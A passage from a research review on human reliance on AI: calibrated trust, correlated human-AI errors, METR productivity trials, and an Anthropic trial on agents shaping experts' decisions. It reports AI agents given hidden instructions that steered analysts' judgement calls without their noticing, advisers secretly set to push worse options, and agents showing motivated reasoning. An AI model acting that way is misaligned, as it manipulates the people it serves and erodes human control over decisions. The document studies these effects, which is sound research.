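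The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment cannot show that answering first works better than the other two. Buçinca and colleagues did not list time among their measures, although the 30-second wait obviously adds time. On a five-point scale, people's average rating of how much they wanted to use the system was 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with immediate suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the rating fell significantly, from 3.75 to 3.44, yet they gained the most from the designs.

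Higher trust is also a poor goal by itself. People who rated their trust in the AI higher were more likely to follow it when it picked the wrong ingredient, but not detectably more likely to follow it when it was right.

A newer experiment found the opposite effect on over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. People who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had about 58% higher odds of accepting wrong advice than people who saw the AI's answer immediately. They also spent an average of 16.4 minutes on the study, compared with 13.8 for the other group. Across both groups, final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's.

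The stakes were imaginary, and the researchers had chosen the AI's mistakes at random, so participants had little chance to discover where it was weak. Still, the result means that answering first is not a dependable safeguard. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, people detecting faked videos did equally well whether they received advice with the task or after they had made a first judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. By contrast, Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often.

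An explanation can help a person catch an AI's mistake if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. When checking is hard, a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on using people and AI together to oversee AI, cites work on disinformation in which written explanations improved non-experts' accuracy but led to blind trust when the AI was wrong.

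Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made the quiz teams 12% more likely to abandon wrong answers. But the teams also responded to superficial features, such as the presence of quotations, even though the soundness of the reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that explanations may work better when people also learn whether their decisions were correct.

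*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pools earlier studies and finds only a weak correlation (0.194) between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it. This is not much of a problem for calibration, because an explanation that exposes a mistake should lower trust in that case.

A confidence score is quick to read, but it helps only if it matches the chance that the answer is right. When quiz teams based a decision on the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, and a score of 90% from one AI did not mean the same as 90% from another.

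Even an accurate confidence score for the AI isn't enough to decide when to rely on it, because the person also needs to know how likely she is to be right herself. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated both probabilities for each case in an experiment where 293 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One version showed people both estimates, and the other two used them to adjust the order of steps or the form of the recommendation. In all three, people relied on the AI more appropriately than when they saw only its confidence, especially when it was wrong, and the human-AI pair got better results. Most of the participants' ratings of the experience did not change significantly.

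Before the work begins, the method requires each person to make a set of predictions and then correct a computer-generated description of how she decides. That effort may be worthwhile for someone who makes thousands of similar decisions, but probably not for occasional use. The possible benefit also depends on the AI, as with Kong and colleagues' simulated rule for ChatBench, which helped with GPT-4o but not with Llama.

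Gor and colleagues recommend showing people, as they work, where an AI has succeeded and failed on each topic. They did not test such a display, but their teams built up similar knowledge by watching. Teams tended to choose the stronger AIs, and they muted AIs up to 30% more on topics where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. A written record could spare people the early mistakes that the teams had to learn from. Researchers could test this by showing the record to a random half of participants and comparing the two halves' accuracy, time and ratings.

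### An AI that agrees or one that corrects

People may trust an AI for reasons that have little to do with how useful it is. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) examines a conflict between earning trust and adding knowledge. In the paper's model, a person keeps her own answer when she feels confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her when she feels confident. The more often the AI contradicts her confident answers, the less likely she is to accept its help when she needs it.

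In an invented example, a user is right in 55% of the cases where she is unsure, and she follows an AI's advice in those cases as often as it agrees with her confident answers. A corrective AI agrees with 70% of her confident answers and is right in 85% of the unsure cases. She follows it 70% of the time when unsure and gets 76% of those cases right. An agreeable AI matches 95% of her confident answers but is right in only 60% of the unsure cases. She follows it 95% of the time and gets about 60% right. If an AI agreed with 95% of her confident answers and was right in 85% of the unsure cases, she would get 83.5% of the unsure cases right.

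Amin and colleagues built an AI that tries to do this by switching between two models. They tested it on pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, with simulated people who were right 65.1% of the time without the AI's help.

| AI | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
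| Trained for the pair's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switches between agreeing and correcting | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The corrective AI achieved complementarity even though it was the least accurate on its own. People performed best with the switching AI, but it would have scored 7.5 points higher working alone. Its advantage over the other designs therefore supports augmentation rather than complementarity.

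The evidence for the conflict is limited because the researchers assumed the link between agreement and reliance instead of observing it in live participants. They also treated trust and reliance as the same thing, which is doubtful because the two are only weakly correlated. Trust that an AI earns by agreeing is not calibrated, since its agreement in easy cases is weak evidence of its accuracy in hard ones. An AI that agrees with a confident person also leaves her confident mistakes uncorrected, as happened with the quiz teams who kept a wrong answer because one AI shared it.

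### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Calibrated trust has little to add if a person and an AI are usually wrong in the same cases. When they give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement in which she could choose better. If each has an error rate of e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is e² + ρe(1 - e). For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, this sets a ceiling on what they can achieve by choosing between their answers:

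| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

Reaching the ceiling would require choosing correctly in every disagreement. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a stricter limit for rules that choose by confidence. In its model, two partners who are each 80% accurate can outperform either alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. When their errors are highly correlated, they tend to disagree in cases where neither has strong evidence, so confidence is a poor guide to which one is right.

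*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compares forecasts by people and language models and finds that their errors are positively correlated, strongly on a benchmark of forecasting questions and more modestly for social-science experiments. The researchers also changed the models' instructions to try to make them err differently, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks.

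AI can also lead the people who use it to make the same mistakes. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people identified targets from a simulated drone. When an instant AI cue was wrong, people were right only 50.2% of the time, and combining the answers of eight people raised accuracy to about 74%, because many had made the same mistake. When a slower AI's cue was wrong, the figures were 61.1% and 100%. The slower AI was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot show that the delay itself made the difference.

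The objection therefore holds for some tasks but not all. The AI in the intensive-care experiment struggled with cases that nurses handled easily without it, so the nurses had much to gain from ignoring it on those cases. The quiz teams and their AIs also had different strengths, though partly by design. Before investing in better calibration, an organisation can compare the mistakes its staff and its AI make on the same cases. If the mistakes are nearly the same, neither better-calibrated trust nor time spent checking the AI will produce many extra correct answers.

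## When does measured speed mislead?

Measured speed misleads when timing ends before someone has checked the AI's work and fixed its mistakes. It can also mislead when people's expectations of the AI determine which tasks researchers are able to time, or when AI changes what people choose to work on. Most of the evidence comes from software development.

### The full time for a task

When an AI drafts a piece of work and a person may check it, the average time per piece is:

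- total time = specifying + waiting + checking + expected repair
- expected repair = f × [d × R + (1 - d) × L]

Here f is the share of drafts with a serious fault, d is the share of those faults that checking catches, R is the time needed to redo a bad draft, and L is the time later lost to an uncaught fault. For someone who never checks, the checking time and d are both zero.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a draft takes 10 minutes to specify and produce and another 10 to check. Redoing a bad draft takes 60 minutes, and an uncaught fault adds 150 minutes of work later.

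| Share of drafts with a fault | Time on a stopwatch for the draft | Total with checking | Total without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 | 10 + 0.2 × 150 = 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 + 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 23 | 10 + 0.05 × 150 = 17.5 |

The stopwatch shows 10 minutes every time, although the actual time needed ranges from 17.5 to 40 minutes and the better policy changes with the fault rate. If the task takes 60 minutes by hand, AI appears to make the work six times as fast. At a 20% fault rate with checking, the work is actually 1.9 times as fast.

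The totals with checking assume it catches every fault. If it catches only half, the total at a 20% fault rate rises from 32 to 41 minutes, and not checking becomes slightly faster. Checking saves time only if f × d × (L - R) is greater than the time it takes. With these figures and perfect checking, the fault rate has to be above 11%. At a 20% fault rate, checking has to catch at least 56% of faults. The professional testers who approved most of Claude Code's dangerous commands were far below that level. False alarms also take time. At a 20% fault rate, needlessly redoing one good draft in ten adds an average of 4.8 minutes per draft.

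Measured time can fail to show the effect of trust even when it includes checking. Suppose half the drafts are on unusual topics and have a 35% fault rate, while the other half have a 5% fault rate, so the average is still 20%.

| Drafts the person checks | Drafting and checking | Total including repair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| None | 10 | 40 |
| Only the unusual half | 15 | 29.25 |
| Only the ordinary half | 15 | 42.75 |

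Someone with calibrated trust checks the unusual half of the cases and has the lowest total time. Someone who trusts the AI in the wrong cases spends the same 15 minutes on drafting and checking, but 13.5 minutes more on repairs.

### The cost of supervising an agent

When an AI agent works through a longer task, a person may also have to answer its questions along the way. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes measuring the benefit of delegation as a ratio:

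leverage = human work displaced / (planning time + time spent on interruptions + review time)

The ratio excludes waiting time because the person can do something else while the agent runs. If the person spends 4 of the 10 drafting minutes in the example specifying the task and 6 waiting, the leverage is 60/(4 + 10), or 4.3.

Loosmore argues that a task requires a certain amount of information to pass between the person and the agent, and that the person can choose only when to supply it. Less detailed instructions lead to more interruptions, and if the person does not resolve those properly, review takes more work. A team could therefore cut its planning time and report faster delegation, but then spend the time saved on checking.

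The argument is theoretical, and Loosmore lists measuring the effort each stage takes as an open problem. The formula assumes that the agent succeeds. Adding the 12 minutes of expected repair at a 20% fault rate lowers the leverage in the example from 4.3 to 2.3. The displaced work is hard to measure because someone has to estimate how long the task would have taken without the agent. Loosmore warns that these estimates tend to be too high when the agent's output looks plausible but is subtly wrong.

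### Developers who believed they were faster

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that they completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The times they reported covered much more than drafting, including any corrections they made after a colleague reviewed the work.

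Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI's effect.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be one reason they kept using it.

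Counting output would have suggested the opposite. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to how long they expected each task to take. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI, so longer code or work split into smaller pieces could not count as a gain.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, and they knew their projects unusually well. One trial with 16 people is also a weak guide to other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the result and estimates that, if effects vary between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials, a repeat of the trial could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even without better AI. The gap between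 what developers believed and what the researchers measured is still a reason to time work rather than rely on people's impressions of speed.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
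|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| New recruits, late 2025 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR also judged the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

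Developers' expectations of the AI therefore determined which developers and tasks METR could measure. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is 30%. If she keeps 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the average saving on the rest is only 17%. Randomly assigning the remaining 70 tasks cannot correct for the missing 30. As her trust in the AI grows and she keeps more of these tasks out, the measured benefit falls, even though the AI is just as useful.

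People can also bias the result after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support for METR's view that the missing tasks lowered the estimate. This reanalysis estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But those estimates come only from tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they cannot show how much AI would have helped with the others. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some of them for reasons unrelated to AI.

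### One person running several agents

In METR's second trial, developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

Suppose a developer gives two agents one task each. For each task, she spends 15 minutes on instructions, the agent runs for 30 minutes and she then checks the result for 15. She writes the second set of instructions while the first agent is running. Each task takes an hour from start to finish, but she completes both in 75 minutes, of which she is busy for 60. If each task would take her an hour by hand, the speed-up depends on the clock:

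| What the researcher times | By hand | With agents | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task from start to finish | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | None |
| The whole session | 120 minutes | 75 minutes | 1.6 times |
| The developer's active time | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A customer waiting for one repair cares about the first, while an employer paying for the developer's day cares more about the second. Active time is the best measure of her effort, provided she uses the gaps productively and doesn't lose time switching between tasks. None of the figures shows whether she checked two agents' work as carefully as she would have checked one's.

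METR's newest trial, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), deals with some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and counting only active human time. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

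Nobody had to work without AI, and participants could not choose tasks that suited it, so the result avoids much of the selection in the previous trial. But the study compared two AIs, so it cannot show how much either one helps compared with none. It was also a pilot on a single task. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, suggests estimating how long tasks would take without AI and timing only people who use it. That would avoid the problem of participants refusing to work without AI, but any error in the estimate would distort the measured speed-up.

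Researchers can also measure the progress of a whole organisation instead of timing individuals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data and interviews with staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of it. Measuring a whole organisation captures the delays and repairs that slow it down, but cannot show which control arrangements or habits of checking produced the gain.

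### More output, less value

AI can also change which tasks people do. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. But when the survey asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

One likely reason for the gap is that people take on tasks that were not worth doing before. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two days. The time saved on that task is large, but without AI she would probably have used a simple chart.

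METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how this affects the calculation. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents, at one hour each, and four hours writing pull requests. In one version, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one and doesn't change the time for a document. If she divides her day as before, she still writes four documents but now completes 4 pull requests a day instead of 0.8.

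| How the researcher calculates the gain | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work, before and after AI | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
| Time for the new day's work, before and after AI | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 times |

The middle row is based on the assumption that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each extra pull request adds less value than the last if the number of documents stays the same. If people choose their tasks sensibly and judge the AI's effect correctly, the gain in value generally lies between the other two figures. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and on which the time saved far exceeds the gain in value. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise treats its estimates of time saved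 on AI-assisted code as an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

The survey is weak evidence for the exact size of either gain. METR recruited participants mainly through online searches and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR could examine public work by two of the seven most enthusiastic respondents, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

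Counts of merged code can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, uses a standard economic model to estimate the resulting gain in research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI sped up nothing else, the gain is √8, or about 2.8 times. The estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times if AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job and AI speeds up important code less than routine code. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, although some colleagues disagree with the model.

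*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, notes that studies use "productivity" to mean completion time, developers' impressions or the number of code changes. The 25% rise in pull requests under Claude Code's auto mode therefore can't be compared directly with a 25% saving in time.

A count of finished work can also leave out checking that falls to someone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. After ten months, the company had nearly reached its goal. Over the same period, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

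The company did not have to undo or fix a larger share of merged changes, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. But serious faults can take longer to appear, and the target did not count the extra reviewing. Engineers also chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues cannot say exactly how much of the increase AI caused.

### Finished work that is wrong

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026), the people who finished the most work usually understood the least about it. The 20 participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a technology company. They had 30 minutes with the same AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task taken from a real hiring test.

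The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a substitute, such as a score for how likely each person was to leave. Unless told otherwise, the agent calculated the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. The resulting model only recovered a pattern the agent had put there, though it appeared to be at least 90% accurate. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a model submitted one with this fault without noticing.

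Ma and colleagues scored completeness by whether the required parts were present, and validity by whether participants had dealt with the missing data and avoided errors like this one.

| How participants planned the work | People | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided the task into steps | 5 | 18% | 65% |

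Participants who delegated less completed less of the work (correlation -0.59) but understood the result better (0.73). Ma and colleagues also report that those who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Validity averaged 62% for participants with a good understanding and 51% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Data science experts were more likely than novices to give up completeness to examine the agent's work. Only two of the eight experts produced a fully working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. The experts' average validity was somewhat higher, at 59% against 50%, though again the difference could be due to chance. Even so, one expert delegated everything to several agents, did not look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

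A manager who measured only completion would have rated one of the designers among the best performers. The designer sent the agent two messages, one with the instructions and one asking whether the result met all the requirements. The notebook was 100% complete, but the designer could not explain how the model worked and had not realised that the data did not record who had left.

Asking participants about their work would not have corrected the ranking. Those who reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their results (correlation 0.68), but their results were no better. Seven of the 12 novices were also less involved than they had predicted, so a questionnaire would have overstated their control.

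The time limit probably made the conflict between finishing and checking seem sharper than it would be in ordinary work. Job applicants had several days for the original test, and the experts might have finished with more time. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is appropriate for a study of 20 people from one company doing one task.

### When speed is a fair measure

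Speed is a fair measure of efficiency when checking is easy and reliable, quality stays the same, and the measured time includes repairs. METR's task of making a program run faster nearly meets the first condition, because anyone can run the program and time it. Automatic tests are less reliable when they cover only part of the job. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents could often write code that did the main thing a task required but lacked documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's required style. A person still had to fix these problems before the project could accept the work.

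If two tools have the same fault rate and need the same checking, a researcher can compare them fairly by timing only the drafts, because faults and checking add the same time to both totals. The percentage saved can still mislead, because it leaves out that added time. In the first example, cutting the draft from 10 minutes to 5 halves the drafting time, but with checking and a 20% fault rate, the total falls only from 32 minutes to 27, or 16%.

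To count repair time, the researcher has to keep timing until the work is usable and include the time colleagues spend checking or fixing it. Some faults appear only months later, after most studies have ended. A researcher who cannot wait that long can still calculate how common such faults would have to be to cancel the time saved. In the example, an unchecked draft takes 10 minutes, compared with 60 by hand, and each fault adds 150 minutes, so the saving disappears if one draft in three is faulty.

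## What do accuracy scores miss about who decides?

Accuracy scores do not record who settled the questions that have no single right answer, such as what to measure or whose interests should count most. A researcher can measure how long work takes to become usable and count its faults without learning whether the person or the AI made those choices. In the randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, the AI agent's preferences settled most of the decisions that mattered. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts still make those decisions when they hand work to an agent.

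### A trial of experts' judgement

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined the service, and its board had to decide whether to extend or end the service. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

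The analysts worked with Claude Code and had to make four decisions on the way to an estimate. Both options were defensible each time, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Before the work began, a virtual coin flip for each decision set which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. It could not invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, gives the share of analysts who chose the agent's option on each decision:

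| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

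The analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. This overstates its influence, because they would have agreed with it by chance in half of the decisions even if they had ignored it. If the agent's preference determines a share s of the choices, and analysts match it by chance in half of the rest, then s + (1 - s)/2 = 0.86, so s = 0.72. The researchers' main measure gives the same figure, with analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

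That was one of four effects the researchers had registered in a public plan:

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | 72 (confidence interval 60 to 83) | Below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether the recommendation conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
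| Whether an analyst abandoned a position already taken | 53 | Below 0.001 |

The last row rests on only 38 decisions, in which the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst who switched had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against two choices in the plan, and the analyst replied by accepting its recommendation. In 77% of decisions, however, the agent stated its preference first. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

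### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. When the agent favoured extending, 54% of analysts recommended extending, compared with 36% when it favoured ending. The difference could be due to chance, and this comparison uses one choice per analyst instead of four. The researchers also point out that an analyst who had an estimate could compare it with the board's threshold, which left little room for persuasion.

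By then, though, the earlier choices had largely determined the answer. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the service, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the registered results, but it suggests that leaving the final decision to a person does little to protect their control if the agent has shaped the earlier steps.

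### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. They recalled most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's.

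These figures show that written reasons are poor evidence of independent judgement. They do not show that anyone was hiding the agent's role, because analysts were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and they could answer honestly without saying where the argument came from. Confidence was no better a guide to this. Analysts who always followed the agent rated their confidence in their conclusions at an average of 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73.

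Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed moderate differences.

Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They told the agent to argue for one side and used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 participants had started, which makes the plan a weaker safeguard, although most reasonable changes to the analysis would probably not eliminate an effect of 72 points.

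An agent may have preferences even without hidden instructions to take sides. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents drew different conclusions from identical numbers depending on how the researchers described the topic. In all three subject areas, agents were most likely to reach a positive conclusion when the description fitted beliefs they had already expressed.

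### Faster work with fewer errors

By the usual measures, the analysts who used AI did well. Another 11 people did the same task after choosing to work without AI, and both Chinese reports give the comparison:

| | With Claude Code (50 people) | Without AI (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Analyses with serious flaws | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |

These 11 people were not randomly assigned to work without AI. People who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who use one in skill, habits or motivation, so the comparison cannot show that the agent caused the improvement. The group is also so small that six flawed analyses out of 11 are compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%.

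Even if the agent did cause the whole improvement, the analysts could still have lost control of the judgement calls. A serious flaw is something like a coding mistake or a misused method, and a good agent prevents many of these. Measuring yield per hectare instead of per unit of cost is a judgement call, so a reviewer looking for errors would not mark it down. In Ma and colleagues' data science task, people who delegated more tended to submit more invalid work, and a check for errors could have exposed at least part of that problem, but in Anthropic's trial even a perfect check would have missed the agent's influence entirely.

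The influence could still determine what happens to the service. Suppose, with invented figures, that the four most cautious choices give an estimated productivity rise of 2%, each more generous choice adds 1 percentage point, and the board's threshold is 3.5%. An analyst will then recommend extending the service if she makes at least two generous choices. Suppose also that she has an independent 86% chance of following the agent on each decision.

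| What the agent favours on all four decisions | Chance that she recommends extending the service |
|---|---|
| The generous options | 99% |
| Nothing, and she picks at random | 69% |
| The cautious options | 10% |

These analyses could each be free of errors and take 65 minutes, so they would look equally efficient. The agent in this example is more consistent than the one in the trial, where separate coin flips usually gave it a mixture of preferences. An ordinary agent that makes the same choices nearly every time would be closer to the example.

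### Measuring reliance without a right answer

The coin flips let Herdağdelen and colleagues measure reliance without ground truth, because they showed how often the analysts' choices changed with the agent's preference. They could not show whether the analysts relied on the agent too much, because neither option had a better expected result. Reliance loss cannot be calculated for the same reason.

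Choosing a standard anyway does not solve the problem. If a researcher counts both options as correct, an analyst who follows the agent every time is never counted as over-relying. If the researcher arbitrarily declares one option correct, the same behaviour counts as good judgement when the agent recommended that option and as over-reliance when it recommended the other.

An experiment with a built-in best answer shows the difference. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people received AI advice on everyday decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one option designed to be the best and three worse ones. Some of the AI advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer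 it by roughly five to eight times. The researchers could call this harm because they knew which option was best. They could not have learned it from participants' opinions, since between 76% and 87% called these advisers helpful.

Asking people how much they relied on the AI has a similar weakness. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a commentary on Anthropic's trial, Turner (2026) notes that people's own reports give an incomplete picture of the AI's influence. He adds that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered.

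Where no answer is correct, a researcher can compare the AI's advice with the person's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which participants faced eight everyday dilemmas and met three AI advisers built from their own values. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants then said which adviser they would consult, let draft a message or allow to act for them. This kind of design can distinguish an adviser that serves a person's values from one that merely reaches the same decision, but it needs an accurate account of those values, which people may not have worked out before they face the choice.

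### Why it can matter who decides

Some reasons for keeping a person in control have nothing to do with better results. The decision about how to weight the farms is an example. Counting every farm equally measures what the service does for a typical member, while giving more weight to larger producers measures what it does for the cooperative's total output. A service that helped small farms and did nothing for large ones could do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Which measure matters more is for the cooperative to decide, through its board or its members, but in the trial a coin flip largely decided it.

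An analyst has little more authority than an agent to settle that question for the cooperative, but she can recognize that the question exists and put it to the board. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and analysts often didn't ask, so a board that read their reports might never have learned that it had a decision to make.

Accountability is a separate concern. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning about a "responsibility gap", in which no person is clearly responsible when an agent's errors, bias or fabricated information cause harm. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, an account of interviews with 17 scientists, holds that researchers remain responsible for work they delegate. Someone who delegates a data analysis therefore needs to know which methods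 the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial could have told the board what they had chosen, but many would have found it harder to explain why they had rejected the alternative, because they had heard a strong case for only one side.

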